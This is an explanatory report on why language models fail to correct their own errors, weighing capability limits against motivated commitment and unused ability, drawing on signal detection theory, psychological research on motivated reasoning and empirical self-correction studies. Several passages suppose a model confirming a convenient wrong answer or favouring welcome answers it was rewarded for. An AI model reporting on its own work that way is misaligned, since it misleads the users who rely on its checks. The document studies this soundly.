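# Why Language Models Fail to Correct Themselves: Attachment to a Conclusion or Inability to Find the Error

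## Two explanations of an uncorrected error, and a third

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes. An obvious remedy is self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own earlier output. This sometimes works, but when it fails, the model confirms its wrong answer, and the cause is hard to tell from outside.

Suppose a shop manager has 400 dollars to spend and asks a model what 17 boxes at 24 dollars each will cost. The model writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, which makes 398. The manager asks it to check its work. The model adds 340 and 58 again, gets 398, and confirms the answer. But 17 × 4 is 68, so the boxes cost 408 dollars and the order is over budget. Current models seldom make mistakes in arithmetic this simple, but the example illustrates a kind of error that is harder to follow in longer problems.

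### How a model comes to reread its own answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, which includes both the user's words and its own. It draws the next token wᵢ from this distribution, P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution from the longer text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that each of the network's several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the text, and that a state can draw on earlier positions but not later ones.

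So once the model has written "58", everything it writes afterwards depends on text that contains that figure. The model can contradict the figure later but cannot delete it.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) explain that the model generates the trace token by token until a marker ends the thinking, then generates a final answer that depends on both the question and the trace. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats the trace as a sequence of sentences, separated from the answer by special tags.

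A trace gives a model room to catch an error before it answers, but reading the trace to find out why an error survived is risky. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), a trace can supply extra steps of computation and a kind of memory, but its content may be wrong, it may give the wrong cause for the answer, and later computation may not use it. A trace may also rationalise an answer the model had already settled on, which *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) raises as a problem for inferring thought processes from traces. If the manager's model had written "17 × 4 = 58, that looks fine" in its trace, the line would fit every explanation of the failure equally well.

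The manager's request is a case of intrinsic self-correction, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, define as a model's attempt to correct its first response without outside feedback. One of their prompts reads "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", and the model gets no indication from a person, tool or answer key of whether anything is wrong. If the manager had said "that's wrong, try again", she would have done part of the model's work by telling it that there was an error. The claim in the paper's title applies to the models of 2023. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, study the same kind of self-correction and conclude that whether it helps now depends on the task, with the clearest benefit where a model can test an answer against explicit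 rules.

### The three explanations

Checking a sum takes several abilities, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues for measuring them separately. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, location is finding where, and repair is producing the right replacement. A model could notice that 398 dollars can't be the total for boxes at 24 dollars each, because 24 is a multiple of 3 and 398 is not. It would then have detected an error without knowing which line contains it. Location means picking out 17 × 4 = 58, and repair means changing 58 to 68 and correcting the total to 408.

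Under a capability limit, the model fails to revise because it cannot do one of these things. Perhaps its computation does not distinguish 17 × 4 = 58 from a correct line. The model should then miss the error wherever it occurs, whether in its own answer, in a message from the manager or in a fresh conversation, and regardless of how much depends on the result. Only help that supplies the missing ability, such as a calculator, should change the outcome.

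Motivated commitment is a disposition to favour a conclusion more than the evidence supports, because the model has already reached it or has some reason to want it. "Motivated" here means that the model needs more evidence to abandon such a conclusion than it would to abandon another, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings. A model with this disposition can multiply 17 by 4, so this explanation predicts that it will object to "17 × 4 = 58" in working attributed to a colleague, but will let the same line pass in its own working or require stronger proof that it is wrong.

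The third explanation, unused ability, is that the model could correct the error, but nothing in the context or its training triggers the check. On this account, the manager's request led the model to repeat the last addition but not to recheck the multiplication. A neutral nudge such as "Work out 17 × 4 again", which doesn't hint at whether 58 is right, should then be enough for the model to write 68 and correct the total. It should do this just as readily whether or not 398 is the convenient answer. But a model with a motivated commitment might also make the correction, since a recomputed 68 is strong evidence, so a successful nudge is only a weak reason to prefer unused ability to motivated commitment as the explanation.

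Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asks whether a model cannot correct an error or merely does not, and uses the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 as an example. The claim is an own error if it appears in the model's turn of the conversation, as if the model had written it, and an external error if it appears in the user's message. Both are injected errors, meaning that the experimenter inserted them, whereas the manager's 398 was a naturally made error, which the model produced itself. If a model corrects the 3 in the user's message but not in its own turn, it evidently can do the arithmetic, so a capability limit does not explain the uncorrected error. Motivated commitment and unused ability both remain possible explanations, because both predict this result.

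Motivated commitment covers two quite different dispositions, a bias towards whatever the model said first and a goal that favours a particular answer. One form of the bias is choice-supportive bias, in which choosing an option increases confidence in it without new evidence. The manager's budget could create a goal of the second kind. A total of 398 is within her limit of 400 and 408 is over it, so a model that leans towards telling her the order can go ahead has a directional motive, a reason to reach one particular answer. An accuracy motive is a reason to be right whatever the answer is. The manager would give the model one by mentioning that she will lose the contract if the total is wrong.

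The exchange about 398 does not show whether the model has a bias towards its first answer or a goal of staying under budget, because 398 is both the first answer and the one that stays under budget. If the model had first written 408, the correct answer, a first-answer bias would favour keeping it, while a goal of staying under budget would make the model's check likely to report a mistake that is not there.

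### Sensitivity and criterion

The share of errors that a reviewer catches depends on both its ability to find them and its reluctance to report them. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify the same problem in tests of whether a model knows when to act. They argue that a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish a model that fails to recognise when it should act from one that recognises this but holds back. To separate the two, they use signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception.

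*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lays out the standard account, in which a judge has some quantity of evidence on each trial and answers "yes" when it exceeds a threshold. For a model that reviews answers, the quantity is how suspicious an answer looks, and "yes" means flagging it as wrong. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some right answers look suspicious, so the two distributions overlap. A flagged wrong answer is a hit, and a flagged right answer is a false alarm.

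Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. It measures how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, and a judge who cannot separate them at all has a d′ of 0. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the judge demands before calling an answer wrong. It is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the two averages, and a positive value means reluctance to flag. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

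d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In an invented example, a model reviewing other people's answers flags 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, its sensitivity is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and its criterion is −½ (0.52 − 1.28), or 0.38. When it reviews its own answers, the same model flags 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. Here z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so its sensitivity is −0.25 + 2.05, again about 1.8, and its criterion is −½ (−0.25 − 2.05), or 1.15. The model is just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it catches far fewer of its own errors because it requires more evidence before flagging an answer.

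Another model might flag 40% of its own wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Its sensitivity falls to −0.25 + 0.52, or 0.27, close to guessing, while its criterion is 0.39, almost the same as for other people's answers. Both models catch 40% of their own errors, so only their false-alarm rates distinguish them.

Unused ability doesn't fit either pattern neatly. Suppose a model checks only half of its own answers, but checks those as well as it checks other people's. It then flags 35% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. By the formulas, sensitivity drops to 1.26 and the criterion rises to 1.02, although the model's ability to check answers hasn't changed.

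| Invented case | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's answers | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| Own answers, higher demand for evidence | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |
| Own answers, lower sensitivity | 40% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Own answers, check runs half the time | 35% | 5% | 1.26 | 1.02 |

The stricter criterion of 1.15 may be the right one rather than a sign of motivated commitment. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the criterion that produces the best long-run results as c = ln β / d′. For a reviewer of answers, β is the odds that an answer is right before anyone checks it, multiplied by the harm of flagging a right answer relative to the harm of passing a wrong one. If the two errors are equally harmful and d′ is 1.8, the ideal criterion is 0.38 when the odds that an answer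 is right are about 2 to 1, and 1.15 when they are about 8 to 1.

Suppose a model reviews 900 of its own answers, 800 right and 100 wrong. With the strict criterion it misses 60 errors and wrongly flags 16 good answers, for a total of 76 bad verdicts. With the lenient criterion it misses 30 errors and wrongly flags 80 good answers, for a total of 110. But if only 600 of the 900 answers are right, the lenient criterion does better, with 150 bad verdicts against 192. So a model whose answers are more reliable than other people's should apply a stricter criterion to its own. A stricter criterion can also be justified when a needless change does more harm than a missed error. At odds of 2 to 1, if it does four times the harm, β is again 8. There is reason to suspect a motive only if the criterion is stricter than the odds and the harms can justify, and even then the excess might be a habit from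 training that has nothing to do with which answer is convenient.

The sensitivity measure, d′, also needs careful interpretation. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that it is a pure measure of ability only if both distributions are normal and equally spread, which simple yes-or-no verdicts cannot test. Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that a language model generates the answer it then judges, whereas a person in a perception experiment only receives the stimulus. A model's own mistakes are probably the ones it is least able to detect, so its d′ could be lower on its own answers because they contain harder errors, even if authorship itself has no effect. A low d′ in the verdicts also does not prove that the network lacks the information. Laubrock distinguishes what the internal states encode about a text from what the answer makes use of, and valid information can be present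 in the states without reaching the answer. In that case, the model has an ability it does not use, which looks the same from outside as a capability limit.

The right remedy depends on why the error goes uncorrected. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items late in a shift. The usual cause is a change in their criterion, and remedies for that would fail if their sensitivity were declining. For language models, Cacioli distinguishes a model that cannot discriminate, which needs better training data or a better architecture, from one that discriminates well but expresses its confidence badly, which needs recalibration. Tsui proposes stronger base models when knowledge is missing, and changes to later training or to how people use the model when knowledge is present but unused. If a model has an ability it isn't using, a reminder to check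 may be enough. A reminder would presumably help less if training had rewarded the model for welcome answers, in which case the reward needs to change. The diagnosis also limits what anyone can infer about a model's goals. If a model cannot work out 17 × 4, the fact that it confirmed a total of 398 is not evidence of which total it favours.

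## Theory: why behaviour alone fits both explanations

Psychologists have argued for decades over a version of this problem in people. Someone may reach a conclusion that flatters them because they wanted to or because they made an honest mistake in handling information, and psychologists can seldom tell which from the conclusion alone.

### Motives or faulty processing

The best-known case concerns how people explain their own successes and failures. In *Motivated Thinking*, Molden and Higgins describe early studies in which people who did well on a test of an important ability tended to credit their talent, while those who did badly tended to blame things like bad luck. Researchers attributed this to a desire to think well of oneself. Critics replied that expectations could explain the pattern without any such desire. Someone who has usually done well expects to do well again, so they can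 reasonably blame an unexpected failure on bad luck.

Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, met the same objection. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews a 1959 experiment in which people described a dull task as enjoyable at the experimenters' request. Initial attitudes to the task were about −0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5, but these people then rated it at 1.35. On the motivational account, they changed their opinion to remove the clash with what they had said. Daryl Bem proposed instead that people have limited access to their own attitudes and infer them from their behaviour, so those who had called the task enjoyable concluded that they must have liked it. Bem's account is easy to apply to language models. A model that rereads its own "398" might treat the figure's presence as evidence that it is right, without favouring 398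 for any other reason.

In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued that neither side could win the dispute between motivational and cognitive explanations. As Kunda summarises their position, researchers could produce both kinds of account for any study, at least any study of how people explain outcomes. If motivational researchers show that people blame luck for their failures, cognitive researchers can reply that those people expected to succeed. If cognitive researchers then show that expectations predict the blaming, motivational researchers can reply that people expect to succeed because they want to. Molden and Higgins call what followed an uneasy armistice, which quietened the public quarrel without reconciling the two views.

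According to Kruglanski (2001), in *Motivation and Social Cognition*, Tetlock and Levi suggested looking for effects that only a motive would produce, such as bodily arousal when a person meets information that contradicts a valued opinion. Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed another of their suggestions and modelled the steps by which people arrive at an explanation. In that model, a motive influences which knowledge a person selects, and that knowledge then shapes the explanation.

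### Kunda's reply and what it makes testable

In Kunda's theory, too, motives work through ordinary memory and inference. An accuracy motive leads people to use the beliefs and strategies they consider most appropriate, and a directional motive leads them to use those they consider most likely to yield the conclusion they want. Finding a cognitive process behind a biased judgement therefore does not rule out a motive. But the theory holds that people adopt the conclusion they want only if they can build a justification for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer.

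An experiment by Klein and Kunda shows both the bias and the limit. Participants expected to play a history quiz with or against a man who had just got a perfect score on a sample of questions. Future partners rated his ability at history higher than future opponents did, but even the opponents rated him above average. The opponents justified their lower ratings by deciding that the average student was good at the quiz too and that luck played a large part.

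This design resolves much of the redescription problem. Both groups saw the same performance, and learning that the man would be an opponent gave no information about his knowledge of history, so prior expectations can't easily explain the difference. Kunda regards random assignment to a motive that carries no information as the main strength of such experiments. In studies that compared people who already differed, such as smokers and non-smokers reading about the risks of smoking, the groups might have held different beliefs from the start.

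The theory also predicts that bias should shrink when the evidence offers little to justify the preferred conclusion. In several studies, people who expected to interact with someone, in one case on a date, liked that person more. The effect was absent in a study where men expecting to date a White woman knew little about her beyond her tastes in things like food and colours, which gave them little basis for a favourable impression. If motives also guide the search through memory, they should affect what people recall. Consistent with this, people whom experimenters had led to think introversion desirable recalled introverted episodes from their own lives faster than people led to prefer extraversion.

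Kunda insists on distinguishing between searching harder and searching in a biased way, which matters for language models too. In one study, participants judged whether a car in a hit-and-run accident was green, as a witness had claimed. People usually ignore how common green cars are, but participants told to answer as the lawyer for the green-car company took it into account. They may have looked for a rule that would help their client, or they may have just thought harder and found a relevant one. To tell which, Kunda wants to see whether people with the same motive drop the rule when it hurts their case, or whether people with opposite motives use different but equally complex rules. By the same standard, a model that thoroughly checks an unwelcome total shows a directional motive only if it checks a welcome total less thoroughly for no good reason.

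Kunda's own theory leaves room for a cognitive explanation. A motive might only lead people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true. Ordinary hypothesis testing would then favour a yes, because people tend to look for cases that fit the hypothesis they are testing, even when they have no stake in the result. In Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, participants had to discover a rule behind triplets of numbers, and many proposed only triplets that fitted their current guess. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that such people need not want to confirm the guess. Kunda concedes that if motives only lead people to ask the question, much of the distinction between wanting a conclusion and expecting it breaks down.

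One result she cites looks more like this report's third explanation, unused ability. People tend to judge research harshly when it contradicts their views, and telling them to be objective did not change this. Asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way removed the bias. They could evaluate the study evenly, but did not do so until they were asked this more specific question.

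### How later reviews judge the dispute

Kruglanski holds that the evidence Tetlock and Levi asked for now exists and shows that motives affect judgement. Much of it is physiological. In a study that Kunda cites, a tranquilliser that suppressed arousal also abolished the attitude change that dissonance normally produces, which is hard to explain if people merely infer their attitudes from what they said. Molden and Higgins describe an experiment in which participants took an intelligence test, rode an exercise bicycle, and learned 1, 5 or 9 minutes later whether they had done well. After 1 minute they still attributed their arousal to the exercise, and after 9 minutes it had faded. They strongly credited ability for success and blamed luck for failure only after 5 minutes, when they were still aroused but no longer connected this with the bicycle. The length of the delay had no bearing on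 their intelligence, so it should not have changed what they expected.

Hahn and Harris are more sceptical. They review experiments from the 1960s in which people saw chips drawn from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and said how sure they were which bag it was. People revised their beliefs in the right direction but by less than probability theory requires, even though they presumably did not care which bag it was. According to Hahn and Harris, people may have misjudged the strength of the evidence from each chip, combined that evidence badly, answered with some random error, or avoided extreme answers. None of these causes involves a motive, so revising too little does not show that a reasoner has one.

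The most recent of these reviews accepts that motivated reasoning exists but doubts that many studies have isolated it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, discuss an "observational equivalence problem" in which people usually already believe what they want to be true, so either the belief or the desire could explain a bias towards it. They describe a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that measured the two separately. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of an invented study of that policy. Some rated the methods without knowing the study's results. Beliefs and preferences both contributed to biased ratings, but Hutmacher and colleagues note that a person's preference could cause their belief, or vice versa.

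They also point out that many studies have no standard for an unbiased answer. If participants rate the strength of an argument on a scale, no rating is the correct one. Research on language models has an advantage here, because a question such as 17 × 4 has a right answer. But the right answer shows only that the model made an error, not how suspicious the model should have been, given what it could compute. Models also have no obvious counterpart to a tranquilliser or a racing pulse, which did much to persuade psychologists that motives were influencing people.

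### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They ask whether an observer can infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways.

An agent's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. Its reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. (For a language model, R may differ from the score its developers used in training.) The planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's abilities, blind spots and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π, that is, if an agent with those abilities and wants would behave exactly as π specifies.

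Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. More observation does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

When more than one explanation fits the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Both camps in psychology used it. Critics of motivational explanations argued that known cognitive processes already explained the results, so there was no need to add motives. Kunda replied that a single motivational process explained many findings that would otherwise each need a separate assumption.

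Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity cannot do this job alone. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Running any planner on its reward yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the policy:

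- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that second reward

On these accounts the agent wants nothing, is perfectly rational, or is perfectly self-defeating. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a believable account of a person would have to be longer, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, which the policy alone does not settle. Even without this conjecture, reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour the same and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot even distinguish a plausible set of wants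 from its exact opposite. Counting computing time as well as program length does not remove the problem.

### A model that keeps eight wrong answers out of ten

Suppose a model has answered ten problems wrongly and a user asks it to check each answer. It corrects two and keeps eight. At least three plausible combinations of ability to find errors and attachment to the original answers produce this behaviour.

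In one explanation, the model is rewarded only for accuracy, with 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it is poor at detecting errors. It recognises two of the ten errors and corrects them, but keeps the other eight because it judges them to be right.

In another, the detector is good but the model also values consistency. It gives two of the answers a 0.95 probability of being wrong and the other eight a probability between 0.6 and 0.85. Its reward is 0.5 for a right final answer, plus 0.4 for keeping its first answer. Assume for simplicity that a revision always puts a wrong answer right and a right answer wrong. If q is the probability that the first answer is wrong, then on average:

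keeping earns 0.5(1 − q) + 0.4

revising earns 0.5q

Revising is worthwhile only when q is above 0.9, so the model corrects two answers and keeps eight. Without the 0.4 for consistency, the threshold would be 0.5 and the model would correct all ten.

The last model has a good error detector and no attachment to its conclusions, but it checks its work only when something in the conversation prompts it to. Two of the ten problems happen to contain such a prompt, perhaps a remark that the figures must add up. The model finds the errors in those two problems and doesn't check the others.

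All three accounts can predict the same two corrections, because the corrected answers may be the ones whose errors are easiest to see, that have the strongest evidence against them, and that come with a prompt.

New tests can separate these particular models. The table gives the number of errors out of ten that each would leave uncorrected.

| Model | Own answers, plain request to check | Same answers, presented as a colleague's | Own answers, with a neutral request to redo each calculation |
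|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detector, wants truth | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Good detector, values consistency | 8 | 0 | 0 to 8, depending on how much certainty the new calculation adds |
| Good detector, checks only when prompted | 8 | 0 if a colleague's work prompts a check, otherwise 8 | 0 |

Suppose the model corrects all ten errors when they appear under a colleague's name. This rules out the poor detector as described, but not a detector that works well on other people's text and poorly on the model's own. If the planner is changed to include that detector, a model whose only goal is truth also fits the new result. The theorem guarantees that such a change to the planner exists for any test results.

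### How far the result reaches

The guarantee is less damaging than it sounds, because the theorem counts any function as a planner. A detector that fails on "17 × 4 = 58" in the model's own turn but succeeds on the same line in the user's turn is possible, but it needs an explanation. A detector that fails exactly when the true total would break the manager's budget needs a stranger explanation. Researchers can reasonably set such planners aside unless they have independent evidence for them. This requires an assumption that does not come from the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann say any observer must make such assumptions. They call them normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what others want.

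The result therefore doesn't refute Kunda's appeal to simplicity. She was comparing two accounts of human psychology and had already excluded people who want nothing or who always defeat their own purposes. Simplicity can still help to choose among the accounts that remain after such an exclusion.

The theorem also concerns one fixed policy, observed from outside. Retraining a model gives it a new policy, and examining the model's internals provides information that no policy contains. The theorem therefore limits what researchers can learn from any number of transcripts, but leaves open what they could learn by examining the internals or changing the model.

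### What can break the tie

Four kinds of evidence could distinguish between the two explanations, but each relies on a different assumption. Agreement between two kinds is therefore stronger evidence than getting the same result twice from one kind.

An experiment can present the same error to a model as either its own or the user's. Attributing any difference in its responses to ownership assumes that the model is equally able to find the error in both versions. This assumption fails if training taught the model to read the user's text more closely than its own, or if users' claims are wrong more often and so deserve more suspicion. Even if the assumption holds, the experiment cannot distinguish a preference for consistency from a check that the model runs only on other people's work.

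Access to a model's internals can reveal how it reached a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show which aim she had, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are high, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are low. But this works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that. Similarly, a researcher who labels a pattern of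 activity in a model "error noticed" has to show that the pattern means this, and that the model could have used it in producing its answer.

The model's training also provides evidence. If developers know that they rewarded correct final answers and never rewarded consistency, a preference for consistency becomes less likely. This assumes that the records are complete and that the model came to favour what training rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar shortcut for people, which explains apparent biases as sensible uses of limited thinking capacity in the environments where humans evolved. They object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly what evolution selected for. A model's training is far better documented than human evolution, but the same doubt applies to inferring a model's goals from what its training rewarded.

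Researchers can also create a motive by giving a model a reason to prefer one answer and an otherwise identical copy a reason to prefer the opposite. The quiz experiment uses this design, which addresses the problem that people usually want what they already believe. If the two copies then err in opposite directions, the motive is the likely cause, provided that the added reason gives no hint about which answer is correct and doesn't change the model's ability to find errors. A positive result shows that a motive can bias the model's checking, but not that a motive made the model keep its eight wrong answers when nobody had given it one.

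## Tests of whether models can find and fix errors

If a model keeps its wrong answers because it lacks an ability, testing its abilities separately should show which one is missing. The early tests strongly suggested a capability limit.

### Early tests of self-correction

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, two rounds of review lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 74.7%. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. On a sample of 200 maths problems, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2, an open model from Meta.

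Accuracy fell because the models replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop self-correction as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. Part of that rise needs no reasoning, because a model that learns one option is wrong has fewer left to choose from. But the difference between the results with and without the answer key suggests that the models' main difficulty was knowing which answers to change. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

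These results are hard to reconcile with a strong attachment to first answers. A strongly attached model would have kept its right answers as well as its wrong ones, so its accuracy would have barely changed.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written on five kinds of task, including word sorting and arithmetic, and labelled each with the position of its first mistake, if it had one. In one trace, PaLM 2 dropped "hypochlorite" partway through sorting four words. People with no special expertise labelled the traces for four of the tasks by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right position, or correctly reported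 that there was no mistake, for only 52.9% of traces.

GPT-4 had not written these traces, so attachment to its own answers can't explain its failures. Models reported errors in many more error-free traces when asked to reason about each step separately than when asked once about the whole trace. Even where step-by-step checking also catches more errors, the gain may partly reflect a looser standard for what counts as an error.

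To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its errors, Tyen and colleagues went back to its own traces. They deleted the first mistaken step and everything after it, had the model write a different step, and let it continue to a new answer. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they cut the trace at a random place. They concluded that models can correct errors well and that finding them is the bottleneck.

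The evidence that finding errors is difficult is stronger than the evidence that repairing them is easy. Even with the true location of the error, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. Deleting the mistake also removes text that the model would otherwise build on, in addition to revealing where the mistake is. Deletion would therefore also help a model that could locate errors but tended to go along with what it had already written.

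Models may also fail to find errors partly because they have not learned how. Tyen and colleagues trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes in four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth. In four of five such tests, the smaller model beat the large version, which had seen only three worked examples and had to judge the whole trace at once.

Since 2023, developers have introduced reasoning models, which write long traces and often recheck their work without being asked. Stav and colleagues found in 2026 that the value of self-correction depends on the task, so the earlier finding that it usually does harm no longer holds in general. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

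### Corrections without detection

A model can also correct an error that it never detects. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and gave 346 wrong answers in total. Each model then judged whether each of its wrong solutions was correct and, in separate trials, tried to correct it.

| Model | Wrong answers | Flagged as wrong | Corrected when asked to check | Corrected with a location hint | Corrected within three rounds |
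|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

The paper is dated January 2026, but two of the models it tests are much older. GPT-3.5-Turbo is from 2023, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, is from March 2024. DeepSeek has used the name DeepSeek-Chat for several successive models.

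Whether a model detected an error did not predict whether it corrected the error. Claude flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong answers but corrected 43, so at least 28 of the answers it corrected were ones it had not flagged.

The likely reason is that a model asked to check its work often solves the problem again, and different steps may avoid the original error. The shop manager's model might next add 24 × 10 = 240 to 24 × 7 = 168, arriving at 408 without finding the error in 17 × 4 = 58. The experiment had randomness turned off, but the request to check changes the text the model is continuing, which can change the steps it writes.

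An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that fresh attempts without criticism can improve accuracy more than criticism does. GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of GSM8K problems right with a single answer. When several copies of the model criticised one another's answers, producing nine responses in all, accuracy rose to 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

The correction rates in the table come only from wrong answers, so changing an answer could not make it worse. A model that readily rewrote everything would score well on this test but might do badly on one like Huang and colleagues', which also included right answers. The detection rates are similarly limited because the paper does not report how often the models flagged right answers. If GPT-3.5 would also have flagged 80% of its right answers, its 81.5% detection rate would reflect almost no ability to tell right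 answers from wrong ones. The large difference between GPT-3.5 and Claude could therefore come from how readily each model calls an answer wrong. The detection prompt also called the text "this solution to a math problem", while the correction prompt called it "your previous solution". Any effect of telling a model that the solution was its own would therefore add to the gap between the detection and correction rates.

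According to the abstract, location hints hurt all three models, but the results show this only for GPT-3.5 and Claude. DeepSeek corrected eight errors with a hint and five without, too few to show a difference either way. The hints were the models' own guesses about the error's location. A wrong guess directs the model to rewrite a correct line and leave the faulty one alone, so the result doesn't conflict with the benefit that Tyen and colleagues found from giving models the true location.

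*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* also argues that stronger models correct fewer of their errors because the errors they still make are "deeper", such as misreading the problem rather than making a multiplication mistake. This is plausible because a strong model has already avoided the errors that are easy for it, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek corrected five of its 30 errors (16.7%), and the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the rates of both weaker models. The models also classified their own errors, which is a poor method because they may not understand them.

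### Recognising a bad thought and abandoning it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared how well reasoning models detect faulty reasoning with how well they recover from it. They asked models to judge a faulty passage, then placed the same passage at the start of the model's own reasoning trace to see whether the model would recover. Most of their results concern five models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill family, which range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

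The passages, which the researchers call thoughts, were unhelpful in one of four ways. One of the 2,064 test questions describes a polynomial p of degree 5 and asks for p(8), which is 3/56. For this question, the four kinds of thought were:

- uninformative, which rambled about working step by step and contained nothing specific to the problem
- irrelevant, which solved an unrelated question about photosynthesis
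- misdirecting, which solved a slightly different question, the value of p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3
- incorrect, which tackled the right question but arrived at 1/9

In the judging test, the models recognised the first three kinds well, and larger models were generally better. The largest were almost perfect on irrelevant thoughts. In the recovery test, the researchers left out the marker that ends a model's thinking, so the model could continue the trace and change course. Without an inserted thought, every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly. Every kind of inserted thought lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original value.

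The models were able to detect irrelevant thoughts but often did not use that ability. Motivated commitment probably does not explain this, because a passage about photosynthesis offers no answer to the polynomial question that a model could favour. More likely, the model continues from the text it has, and nothing prompts it to check whether that text is about the right question.

The effect of model size supports this reading. When the researchers inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant thought, the smallest R1-Distill model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, even though the largest was better at recognising such thoughts. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Larger models were more likely to continue the irrelevant thought, perhaps because they are better at predicting where a text is going from a short sample.

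Yang and colleagues also read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short thoughts. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant line of reasoning. In 29, it rechecked something at least once, but only within the line it was already following. The manager's model did the same kind of check when it redid the addition of 340 and 58 but not the multiplication.

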